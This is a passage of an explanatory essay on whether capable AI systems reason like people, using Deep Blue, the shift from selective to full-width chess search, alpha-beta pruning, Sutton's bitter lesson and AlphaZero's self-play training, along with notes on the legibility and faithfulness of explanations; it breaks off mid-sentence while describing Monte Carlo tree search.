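# Humanlike reasoning and alien search in capable AI systems

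## What does it mean for a machine to reason like a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems play chess, prove theorems and write software at or above the level of skilled people. Since the early chess programs, researchers have disagreed about whether machines get that good by reasoning in ways people would recognise or by computation unlike anything in human thought. The answer matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside AI systems, because their job is easier if those systems use ideas that people already have. Developers also hope to supervise AI by reading its written reasoning, which helps only if people can follow that reasoning and it is true.

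"Humanlike" means resembling how people do a task. The word can apply to several things about a machine, and a single chess move is enough to show how they differ.

### One move, two routes

On 10 February 1996, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played Black in the first game of his match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. During the game, Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where Black could easily take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move" and explained how a person would arrive at it. Giving up the pawn broke Black's pawn structure and opened the board. White seemed to have no forced way to win the pawn back, but Black's pawns were loose and the black king was somewhat exposed. Kasparov's instinct was that White would probably regain the pawn and have a better position.

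Deep Blue instead calculated the continuations as far as the point, six moves later, where White regains the pawn, so in its calculation there was no sacrifice. Six moves by each side make twelve single moves, which chess programmers call ply. Three weeks after the match, the engineers' manager, Chung-Jen Tan, told Horgan in an interview for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the machine looked at every possible move to a depth of twelve ply. It followed some lines further. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' technical account, puts the 1996 machine's speed at 50 to 100 million positions a second.

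A chess program needs a rule for turning the millions of positions it examines into a single move. The positions form a game tree, the branching set of all continuations from the current position. The tree grows quickly. White has 20 legal first moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 continuations after one move each. No program can follow every continuation of a typical position to the end of the game, so programs stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching further. They then work backwards through the tree by minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best reply.

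Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are in pawns, and positive numbers favour White.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score White can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Black wants the lowest score, so move A leads to −1 and move B to +0.5. White wants the highest of those and plays B:

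max(min(3, −1), min(1, 0.5)) = max(−1, 0.5) = 0.5.

Averaging would have picked A (1 against 0.75), but the average includes a reply that a competent opponent will not play. In a deeper tree, the program applies the same rule from the bottom up, alternating between the lowest and highest scores. It can therefore offer a pawn without any notion of a sacrifice, because a twelve-ply search reaches positions where White has regained the pawn, whereas a search that stops right after Black's capture scores White as a pawn down.

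### Outputs, concepts and process

A machine is humanlike in its outputs if it gives the answers that people give. Deep Blue's pawn move passes that test.

It can also be humanlike in its concepts. A concept here is a property of a position, or of any other input, that can be useful for the task, such as the safety of the king. Campbell and colleagues describe an evaluation function that added up the values of around 6,400 features in 1996, including king safety, and about 8,000 in the 1997 version. Kasparov's claim that computers judge positions primarily by counting material therefore understates what this one did. One set of features dealt with rooks on files, the columns of the board. For each file, the chip looked up a value based on whether an enemy pawn stood there, whether the rook's side had pawns there, what blocked the way, how many rooks there were and how central the file was.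 A chess teacher would recognise everything on that list. The machine used these human concepts because people had built them in. People had also set most of the weights by hand.

This makes it easy to misjudge where a humanlike move came from. In the second game of the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue prepared to double its rooks on a file, a plan that human players know, and The Independent's chess column reported that the machine had worked it out "from first principles". But Campbell and colleagues describe one feature of Deep Blue's evaluation as critically important to that game. It gave a rook about half the value of an open file even when a pawn stood in the way, provided the pawn might capture an enemy pawn. So at least some of what looked like discovery was chess knowledge that the engineers had supplied.

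The remaining sense, humanlike process, means going through something like the steps a person goes through. Deep Blue's process is only slightly humanlike, since no person examines billions of positions to choose a move. But people do calculate variations too, and Deep Blue's designers made it search forcing lines more deeply than others partly because strong players do. (Claude Shannon had distinguished exhaustive from selective search in 1950.)

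Kasparov asked in 1996, and again in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch* after losing the 1997 match, whether AI has to copy human thinking exactly or should be judged by its results. The result seems like enough to judge a single move, but it doesn't show how the machine will handle the next position. Once Kasparov understood how Deep Blue had found a humanlike pawn move, the rest of the 1996 match became easier. In one game he slightly changed the order of a well-known opening, and the machine, unable to match the position to its database, calculated without finding a good plan. A person would have carried on despite the change. Kasparov won the match 4–2, having learned more from the machine's process than from its one humanlike move. That knowledge was soon out of date. By Kasparov's own account, the usual anti-computer strategy worked in the first game of 1997 and never again, and the improved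 machine won 3.5–2.5.

### Legible and faithful

Reasoning is legible if a competent person can follow it, whether or not a person would have thought of it. For example, most people who learned long multiplication at school would not compute 13 × 24 by repeated doubling, but a digital circuit can, since doubling is trivial in binary. Thirteen is 8 + 4 + 1, and doubling 24 three times gives 48, 96 and 192, so the answer is 192 + 96 + 24 = 312. Someone new to this method can follow it in about a minute.

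Reasoning can have too many steps for a person to follow, even when every step is simple. In Horgan's interview, IBM's spokesperson suggested that the team explain Deep Blue's moves in the first game. Campbell answered that this was hard because the search covered something like 20 billion moves. The machine printed only its principal line, the best play it had found for both sides. Anyone who plays chess can read such a line, but it leaves out the refutations of all the other moves, which are most of the reason for the choice.

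An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

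The best-known examples of such explanations come from people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word-association task. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent, and across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the cues when explaining their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

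That answer may sometimes have been right. If 10% would have given the target word anyway, about half of the cued students who gave it did not need the cue. But the other half, who did need it, gave the same sort of reason. The stockings are a clearer case because there was no difference in quality to detect.

Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that it gives no general reason to distrust introspection, because it tests whether people know what caused their decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. That may well be right, but the shoppers' explanations still don't identify what made them choose the right-most pair, and an overseer who wants to predict the next choice needs to know the cause.

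### Experts who cannot say how they know

Much of human skill is tacit. People can use it without being able to put it into words, so humanlike reasoning is not always legible. Kasparov, for example, justified the pawn sacrifice by listing some features of the position and then relying on instinct to judge them as a whole.

Eye-tracking offers some evidence of how much thinking happens before words. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) showed 17 experts and 17 club novices positions with a tempting, familiar-looking checkmate in one corner that did not work. Starting from the centre of the board, experts looked at that corner after 0.4 seconds on average, and novices after 0.7, which is too fast for a spoken argument to have guided them there. Sheridan and Reingold also describe a 2008 experiment by Bilalić, McLeod and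 Gobet, in which experts found a familiar checkmate in five moves and then said they were looking for a faster one. Their eyes stayed on the squares of the solution they already had, and they missed a checkmate in three. So even an expert can sincerely give an inaccurate report of their own search.

Mathematicians tell similar stories. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré's recollection that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. A proof written afterwards can be easy to follow without showing how anyone found it.

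### Inside a neural network

The builders of most current AI systems are in a similar position. A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, with adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero. With inputs 1, 0 and 2 and weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, a unit computes 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. The numbers the layers compute for a given input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the final layer gives better answers. Deep Blue's engineers wrote in a feature named "king safety", but nobody does this for a neural network, and if such a feature forms during training, it has no label.

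*Limits to Legibility* (Kulveit, 2022) uses the Go-playing program AlphaGo to argue that demanding legible reasoning has a downside. It responds to *Epistemic Legibility*, in which the blogger Elizabeth argues that being easy to argue with is a virtue, separate from being correct. AlphaGo combines tree search with a neural network. Kulveit argues that the search is legible because its argument is a sequence of board positions, but that the network is more important. The network supplies something more like a feeling about how promising a position is, distilled from a huge number of games. Human mastery often combines explicit reasoning and trained intuition in a similar way.

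What happens, then, if people insist on reasons? The program could search for a few continuations that happen to agree with the network's verdict and present those. They might persuade an onlooker, who would come away with only a superficial idea of why the network rated the position as it did. Kulveit thinks people do this as well, reaching a conclusion by trained intuition and then generating an argument for it. Pressure for legibility rewards the argument-generating part. It can also make the decisions worse, as it would for a Go master who had to play only the moves that were easiest to justify. And if someone refutes the made-up argument, everyone may discard a sound judgement along with it. Kulveit would rather people admitted that a judgement was a black box and described the experience behind it. (The post still favours somewhat more transparency for society as a whole.)

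Kulveit extends the comparison to disputes about AI safety, likening a newcomer weighing up two experts to a novice watching two Go masters disagree. A reader replying to *Limits to Legibility* thought the analogy failed here. Go masters have won many games, which let outsiders check their expertise and gave the masters the feedback that trains good intuition. The reader argued that gut feelings about AI safety have had no comparable test, and that arguments others can check are one of the few substitutes. Someone answered in the same thread that experts in AI safety do have a record, their past research and arguments, which is about as hard to check as high-level mathematics. The objection seems mostly right, and Kulveit's claim should carry the condition that unexplained judgement deserves trust roughly in proportion to how often, and how clearly, it has been shown to be right or wrong.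 Chess and Go provide unusually frequent and clear feedback of this kind.

Researchers can examine a network's activations without relying on an explanation from it. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small model trained to detect a concept from the activations. To look for king safety in chess, researchers collect many positions, label each king safe or unsafe, and record the activations *a* at one layer. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the sum *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b* is positive for safe kings and negative for unsafe ones. If the probe also works on positions it was not fitted to, the layer carries information about king safety in an easily readable form. This doesn't establish that the network uses the information to choose a move. Because a person supplies the labels, the method can also find only concepts that someone thought to look for.

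Many language models, which are neural networks that learn to produce text, write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. It is usually legible and often reads like a person working through a problem, but reading alone cannot settle whether it is faithful to the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

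### Three claims about capability

People who say that capable machines will, or won't, think like us may have any of these claims in mind:

1. **Capability requires a humanlike process.** Deep Blue is already a counterexample in chess. Joseph Hoane, one of its programmers, told Horgan that techniques which tried to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". The claim could still hold for tasks where fast search gets nowhere.
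2. **Capability brings humanlike concepts.** On this view the useful ideas are features of the task, and any good enough learner will find them. Deep Blue cannot test this, because people gave it its concepts. A fairer test is a system such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.
3. **Capability leaves reasoning that people can read.** This could be true even if the other two are false, as when a machine finds a proof by an alien search and a mathematician can check every line. It could also be false of a machine that thought exactly as a grandmaster does, and had nothing to offer but its instincts.

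## Why did exhaustive search beat selective search in chess?

Most early chess programs examined only a few moves in each position, as people do. By the late 1970s the strongest programs examined every legal move to a set depth, as did their successors up to Deep Blue. The change disappointed many AI researchers, who had expected a good program to choose what to study much as a master does. Exhaustive search won largely because nobody could write reliable rules for which moves to ignore, and a mathematical shortcut greatly reduced the computation needed to consider them all. Still, the winning programs were more selective than the phrase "brute force" suggests.

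### Shannon's two strategies

The mathematician Claude Shannon described both approaches in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), eight years before the first report of a complete working program. A Type A program uses full-width search, or brute force. It follows every legal move to a fixed depth and picks its move by minimax. A Type B program uses selective search. It follows only moves that pass some test of plausibility and continues each line until the position settles down.

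Shannon expected Type A to be slow and weak. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side multiplies the number of lines by roughly a thousand, and three moves by each side give about a billion positions. Even at a microsecond per position, which Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move. It would still search only three moves ahead, and it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as if it had won a queen.

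Strong players seemed to look further ahead while examining far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to choose a move in various positions while thinking aloud. In the example that Shannon reproduced, the master examined 16 variations, the longest of them four and a half moves deep, and considered 44 positions in all. This is one master in one position, and the count leaves out any moves the master dismissed without mentioning them. But even if the true number were ten times higher, Shannon's Type A machine would have to examine about two million times as many positions as the master.

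To make a program somewhat more selective, Shannon proposed two functions. The first, *g(P)*, equals 1 if position *P* is unsettled, for instance because a pawn attacks a rook, and 0 otherwise. The program searches each line for about two moves, then continues until *g* is 0 or the line reaches about ten moves. The second, *h(P,M)*, rates whether move *M* is worth exploring. Checks, captures and attacking moves get high values, and a move needs a higher value to be explored as the line gets longer. Shannon also saw that *h* could wrongly reject a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it. Such a move looks bad but is often very strong, because taking the piece may be a mistake.

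Shannon thought a chess program's strategy should suit the computer rather than copy a human player. Computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising things, so he thought they should calculate more than people do, and use a little selection only to make the calculation go further.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made a stronger case for imitation in 1958. People examine very few positions and still play well, so they argued that the skill must lie largely in choosing what to examine. Their program worked from goals, such as keeping material level or controlling the centre. It generated moves to serve each goal and ignored all others. If such a program had become strong, it would also have been evidence about how people think.

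### How a plausible-move generator fails

Selection saves an enormous amount of work. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*. Four plies therefore give

35⁴ = 1,500,625 lines.

A program that keeps five moves in each position has only 5⁴ = 625 lines to follow.

A plausible-move generator picks the five. It lists the legal moves, scores each one by rules of thumb and keeps the best few. The best-known early example was in MacHack, which Richard Greenblatt and colleagues wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, MacHack kept 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7 moves at successive plies, which makes 127,575 lines at five plies. In *The Adventure of Chess Programming (Part 2)* (2019), the journalist Frederic Friedel compares that figure with about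 102 million for a full-width search, assuming 40 legal moves per position. MacHack was stronger than every earlier program and most casual players.

Now suppose that a generator keeps the right move 95% of the time and that its mistakes are independent. A line of ten plies survives only if the generator keeps all ten of its moves, and the chance of that is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the generator is right 95% of the time at each move, the program's search omits the line on which its decision should depend in four cases out of ten. At 99%, it still omits that line about once in ten. Mistakes are also probably not independent. They are likely to cluster in positions full of sacrifices and threats, where missing a single move can lose the game, so a 95% average could hide much lower accuracy in those positions.

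Selective search has a circular problem with sacrifices. The generator has to judge a move from the current position, but whether a sacrifice works depends on what happens several moves later, which is what the search is meant to determine. Marsland calls this inability to predict the future from a static score the "death knell" of selective search. Programs were especially prone to fall for decoys, where the opponent offers something to trap a piece. Programmers tried scoring positions inside the tree more carefully, but this took too much time.

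Masters pruned moves far more severely than MacHack did, presumably with fewer disasters. Shannon thought they were guided by hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations recognised from experience. He noted that a person can grasp a general idea from one or two examples, whereas a computer needed an exact definition with every exception spelled out. Much of a master's selection is tacit, and programmers could put only the explicit part into a generator. The failure of plausible-move generators is therefore evidence against written-down rules for selection, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine could select moves as masters do.

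### Alpha-beta pruning

Programmers also found a way to skip most of the tree without changing the result. The small tree in the previous section shows how. White could choose between move A, with replies worth +3 and −1, and move B, with replies worth +1 and +0.5.

Suppose the program has finished searching B and calculated that it guarantees White +0.5. It then searches A, starting with the reply worth −1. Black can always choose that reply, so A is worth at most −1, and the program drops it without examining Black's other reply. White would still play B whether the other reply was worth +3 or +300.

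Alpha-beta pruning is named after two bounds that the program carries through the tree. Alpha is the score that the side to move can already guarantee, and beta is the most that the opponent will allow. The program abandons a line once it falls outside these bounds. Unlike a plausible-move generator, which discards moves that look bad, alpha-beta discards only moves that cannot change the result of the search.

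The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had looked first at the reply worth +3, it would have had to examine the −1 reply as well. In the best case, it tries the strongest move first everywhere. To reject a bad move, it then needs only one good reply. To be sure that the reply really is good, however, it has to check every answer to it. Levels with one move therefore alternate with levels with all moves, and only about half of the levels multiply the size of the tree. With *W* moves in each position and a depth of *D* plies, the number of final positions is

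*W*^⌈*D*/2⌉ + *W*^⌊*D*/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding half of *D* up and down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof of this to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore.

For 35 moves per position and four plies, the formula gives 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 positions, about twice the square root of the 1,500,625 in an unpruned search. At eight plies it gives about 3 million instead of 2.25 trillion, so a program with ideal ordering can search eight plies by examining about twice as many positions as an unpruned search to four.

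Shannon's case against Type A looks different after this calculation. A billion positions at a microsecond each take more than 16 minutes. With 30 moves, six plies and ideal ordering, the program needs only 2 × 30³ − 1 = 53,999 positions, or about a twentieth of a second. Shannon could not have known this, because alpha-beta came several years later. (Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1958 paper already contained pruning of this sort, though Knuth and Moore traced the idea further back, to John McCarthy's group at MIT.)

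Some selective programs also used alpha-beta. With five moves per position, it reduces the lines searched at four plies from 625 to 49 in the best case, so selection still lets a program search deeper. But with alpha-beta and ideal move ordering, each extra ply multiplies a full-width program's work by only √35, or about 5.9. That is not much more than the factor of five for a program that keeps five moves without alpha-beta, and the full-width program never discards a good move within its search depth.

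No program can order its moves perfectly, since that would require knowing the answer in advance. With the worst possible ordering, alpha-beta saves nothing. Programmers found several ways to get a good order cheaply:

- Iterative deepening searches to one ply, then two, then three, and starts each time with the best line from the search before.
- A transposition table stores positions that the program has already searched, along with the best move found there.
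- The killer heuristic first tries a reply that has just refuted some other move, since it may refute this one too.

Early experimenters were surprised to find that iterative deepening often took less time than going straight to the full depth, even though it repeats the early plies. In Marsland's tests, the best combination of such methods came close to the theoretical minimum at odd depths.

Full-width programs still used much human chess judgement to decide which moves to search first. The rule "look at captures first" is sensible, but in a plausible-move generator it can lose the game by causing the program to discard the right move when that move is a quiet one. In a full-width program, the same rule can at worst waste time, because the program still searches the quiet move later.

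### The programs that changed sides

David Slate and Larry Atkin, at Northwestern University, had little obvious reason to abandon selective search. Their program had won the first three US computer chess championships without losing a game, according to *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), a news release from ACM, the computing society that ran the event. The last version, Chess 3.6, used its evaluation function to pick the best few moves in each position.

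Slate and Atkin nevertheless thought the program was bad and had been lucky. In an account that the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes, they said it played like a weak club player and expected its luck to run out. They had become deeply dissatisfied with its plausible-move generator. After a suggestion from the psychologist Peter Frey, they switched to full-width search, which they called "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

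The new program, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship with three wins and a draw. In January 1974 it scored 4.5 out of 6 in a tournament with 50 people. *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020) puts that performance at a rating of 1736, a decent club standard. The later 4.x versions won several more national titles and the 1977 world computer championship.

Slate and Atkin had rewritten the whole program, not just the search, so better code probably accounts for some of the improvement. The old program was so messy that they had trouble even finding its evaluation function. Selective programs also remained competitive for years. One of them, Chaos, beat Chess 4.0 at the first world computer championship in 1974, and another, Awit, tied for second at the 1983 world championship in New York.

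Mikhail Botvinnik, an electrical engineer who had been world chess champion for most of the years from 1948 to 1963, led the Soviet team that designed Pioneer. The program used general principles of chess to cut the search down drastically. But the first world computer champion was Kaissa, a rival Soviet program that used full-width search. Friedel, who met Botvinnik several times, found that this clearly pained him. Pioneer never had enough computing power, though, so its failure doesn't settle how good Botvinnik's idea was.

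Stronger evidence comes from programmers who had invested in selective search and then moved away from it. Blitz's programmers had used a quick local score to discard moves, but they often found that the time saved was not worth the risk. When they got access to a Cray supercomputer, they switched to full-width search, and Cray Blitz won the 1983 world computer championship. Greenblatt moved away from selection only partly. By about 1980, MacHack's errors were troubling him, and he had designed Cheops, special hardware to run a brute-force search alongside it. He described Cheops to Friedel as a "blunder blocker and brilliancy finder".

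At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess. Belle and Chaos tied for first place at the 1980 world championship, and Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search can more than make up for a lack of knowledge. A play-off is a small sample, but Belle also earned a US master rating in 1983, which requires many games against people.

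### What happened to the knowledge-based programs?

David Wilkins's Paradise, the most impressive selective program of the period, hardly competed. It analysed a position at length, drew up a small set of plans for winning material, and then searched only to check whether a plan worked. It usually looked at one move per position, except when a defence failed. It did not retry a plan from earlier in a line unless something relevant had changed. Paradise worked through a combination much as a person does.

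On a standard set of sharp middlegame positions, Paradise did better than a typical strong club player and two full-width programs, Chess 4.4 and Tech, while searching a small fraction of the tree that those programs searched. But it ran in a slow version of the programming language Lisp and took nine times as long as the other programs. The test positions also all contained material to be won, which is a large hint that a player in a real game does not get. Paradise is therefore good evidence that humanlike selection can find tactics, but weak evidence that it could have played whole games at the top level.

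Hans Berliner, of Carnegie Mellon University, also worked on putting knowledge into programs. He and Murray Campbell, later one of Deep Blue's builders, wrote a program for endings in which each side has a king and three pawns. It treated groups of pawns as single units, called chunks, and Marsland reports the claim that it became the world's foremost expert on such endings. Knowledge was evidently very effective in a small enough part of chess. For complete games, Berliner and Carl Ebeling worked on Hitech, one of the top programs of the mid-1980s, which combined knowledge of patterns with custom chips that generated moves quickly.

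### From Belle to Deep Blue

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for the next line of machines, recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that one original aim was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran perhaps a thousand times faster. Campbell and colleagues report that ChipTest, the first machine in the line, searched about 500,000 positions a second, and its successor, Deep Thought, about 700,000. In 1988 Deep Thought achieved a grandmaster-level rating of more than 2650 over 25 consecutive games.

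David Levy's results show how quickly chess computers improved. Levy, an international master, had bet that no computer would beat him, and he won the bet in 1978 against Chess 4.7. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz 4–0 by exploiting computers' usual weaknesses. In December 1989 he lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a defeat recorded in a book with a preface by Belle's co-designer, Thompson (1990). Kasparov still beat Deep Thought decisively that year.

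The 1997 Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole system sustained about 200 million. In a typical twelve-ply search, one of its 30 processors searched the first four plies in software, then all 30 searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. By the end the machine was searching close to 40 billion positions for each move.

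Hsu also credits chess knowledge. After Levy's win in 1984 and Kasparov's in 1996, he concluded that both machines had lost partly because of gaps in their chess knowledge that a person could find and exploit. The team therefore prioritized fitting chess knowledge onto the new chip over making it fast. More software work could have made the whole system two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge instead. They also made the evaluation weights adjustable and changed some between games of the 1997 match.

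Other programs had shown how search can fail without enough knowledge. In a 1979 game against Chaos, Duchess shuffled its bishop around for 21 moves, unable to find a way to make progress. Officials stopped the game after move 111. Examining every move didn't help because a winning plan required looking much further ahead than Duchess could search.

### How exhaustive were the winners?

None of the successful programs searched to a fixed depth and stopped. A program that did would suffer badly from what Berliner named the horizon effect. Marsland gives an example in which a white bishop is about to capture Black's queen. Black can block the bishop with a pawn, White takes the pawn, and Black blocks with another. Four of these blocks take eight plies, so an eight-ply search ends with the queen still on the board. The program may therefore give away four pawns to save a queen it will lose anyway.

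Programs deal with this using quiescence search, which continues beyond the set depth until the position is quiet. In the simplest version, the side to move can capture or accept the position as it stands, and the search ends when neither side has a capture worth making. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the work by two to four, while searching four more plies can multiply it by up to a thousand. Quiescence search is very selective, ignoring almost every quiet move, and it takes up at least half of a typical program's time.

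Search extensions apply the same idea higher up the tree. Deep Thought's designers introduced singular extensions, which search further when one move looks much better than all the alternatives. In 1997, Deep Blue reached about 40 plies along forcing lines, compared with about 12 elsewhere. Its software handled under 1% of the positions but controlled about two thirds of the depth, so the designers could make the software's part of the search as selective as they liked.

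Two later methods brought back something closer to Shannon's move screen. Null-move pruning assumes that moving is nearly always better than passing. The program lets the opponent move twice in a row and searches the result to a reduced depth. If the program's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program stops there, because a real move would presumably be even better. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every available move makes things worse, so programs have to be careful in endings. Move reductions are a simpler method, in which the program searches moves late in its ordering less deeply than early ones, then searches a late move to full depth if it turns out surprisingly well.

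These methods can go wrong, as plausible-move generators did. Marsland warned in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (1986) that discarding moves by how they looked was "error prone and dangerous". But the newer methods base the decision on a shallower search, which may show that a sacrifice works, and a move searched to reduced depth can be searched again more deeply. The Chessprogramming wiki describes most current programs as closer to Type A with some features of Type B.

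Shannon had asked for two improvements in Type B. One, following forceful lines until the position settles, became standard in nearly all strong programs. The other, picking the plausible moves in advance, failed when programs used a quick score to rule out moves permanently. It returned in a form that let programs reconsider the moves they had ruled out.

### McCarthy's fruit flies

Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician, had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in much of their early work. John McCarthy, who had helped to start both AI research and computer chess, complained in words quoted in HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* that competition and commerce had displaced the science, as though geneticists had "organized fruit fly races" and put their efforts into breeding winners. A month after Deep Blue's victory, he published a review of a book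 about the Kasparov matches, titled *AI as Sport* (1997).

Much of the improvement in computer chess since Deep Blue must have come from better programs. Kasparov observed in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018) that a smartphone app could by then be stronger than Deep Blue. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one of Deep Blue's chess chips did for one position, so Deep Blue's sustained speed was equivalent to about 8 trillion instructions a second. A 2018 phone managed perhaps a hundredth as many, so faster chips can't explain how it caught up.

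McCarthy has a better case about which ideas got attention. Paradise did well even though it was slow and searched very little, and an obvious next step was to make it faster and see how far it went. Marsland notes that the competitive programs of the 1980s used neither Wilkins's ideas nor Jacques Pitrat's similar work on planning. A team with a tournament every year had little reason to spend several years on a planner that might never catch up. Even Thompson, whose machine had done much to establish the brute-force approach, hoped in 1990 that Go would serve AI as a fruit fly "where chess has failed".

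Many researchers had believed that expert play required something like expert thought. The results of public tournaments made that belief very hard to keep. Without them, researchers might have held on to it for longer.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in machine learning, drew a much more favourable conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. Sutton says this always helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who uses search or learning to exploit cheaper computing. His first example is chess, where researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game lost to "massive, deep search" and, by his account, took the defeat badly.

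The events of the 1970s fit this well. Slate and Atkin replaced human-style selection with a simpler method and kept winning, and Cray Blitz made the same change as soon as it had a fast enough computer. Alpha-beta also fits, even though it works by avoiding computation, because it uses no knowledge of chess, applies to any game of this type, and saves more as the search gets deeper. Hsu puts the gain at up to 40 billion times for a search of Deep Blue's size, far more than any hardware project could have delivered.

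Deep Blue fits Sutton's argument less well. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen replied to Sutton that the machine owed its success to expert chess knowledge as well as search, and that its builders had drawn many of its features from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. Hsu's priorities support Nielsen, because his team already had the fastest chess machine in the world and could have made it faster, but chose to add knowledge. By 1997 there was no sign that adding knowledge had stopped improving the machine's play.

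The chess record up to 1997 therefore supports a narrower claim than Sutton's lesson. Human knowledge worked badly when programmers used it to exclude moves from the search, because the program could not then correct a mistake. But it was useful for scoring positions and ordering moves, where more search could make up for many of its errors.

Sutton could answer that the lesson is about the long run, and that programs built on hand-written chess knowledge did eventually lose to programs that learned the game for themselves, including which moves to search. Nielsen accepts this but objects that "ultimately" doesn't help a researcher plan the next five or ten years. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach, tried in 1997, would have lost heavily to Deep Blue. He admits he has no evidence for this, but it is very plausible, because the approach depends on huge amounts of computing power that researchers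 couldn't get then.

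## Was AlphaZero a return to selective search?

In late 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which beat the best conventional chess program of its time while searching about a thousandth as many positions. A neural network, trained on games the program played against itself, picked out the moves worth searching. AlphaZero therefore did much of what Shannon had wanted from a Type B program, except that it never ruled out a move for good. But it didn't settle the argument in favour of selective search, because the strongest engine of 2026 still examines millions of positions a second.

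### Learning from its own search

Go programmers had to give up on hand-written knowledge sooner than chess programmers did. Nobody found rules of thumb that worked well for Go, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, so programs had to learn the game from data. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, had two neural networks: a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that predicted the winner. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, then played against different versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

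Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe AlphaZero's training in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. One network does both jobs. For any position, it computes a probability *P* for each legal move and a value *v* between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The weights start out random, so the first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a cycle:

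1. Before each move, the program runs a search of 800 simulations, using the current network as a guide.
2. It picks a move at random, favouring moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. The same network plays both sides.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the weights to bring *v* closer to *z*, and *P* closer to each move's share of the visits, π.

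In symbols, training reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *P*,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as its probabilities approach the search's visit shares.

Training the network to copy the search improves its choice of moves. Suppose the network gives a move a 5% chance, but the search finds good continuations after it and spends 300 of its 800 visits there. The training target for that move is then 300/800, or 37.5%. Later networks will propose the move straight away, leaving later searches more time to explore what follows it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this as repeatedly combining the network with search to make a stronger player, then distilling that player's choices back into the network.

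AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After four hours it was already outperforming Stockfish, the open-source engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

### Which move to examine next

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the game tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network hasn't scored. The network scores it, and the program includes that score in the running average for every move along the way.

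At each step down, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

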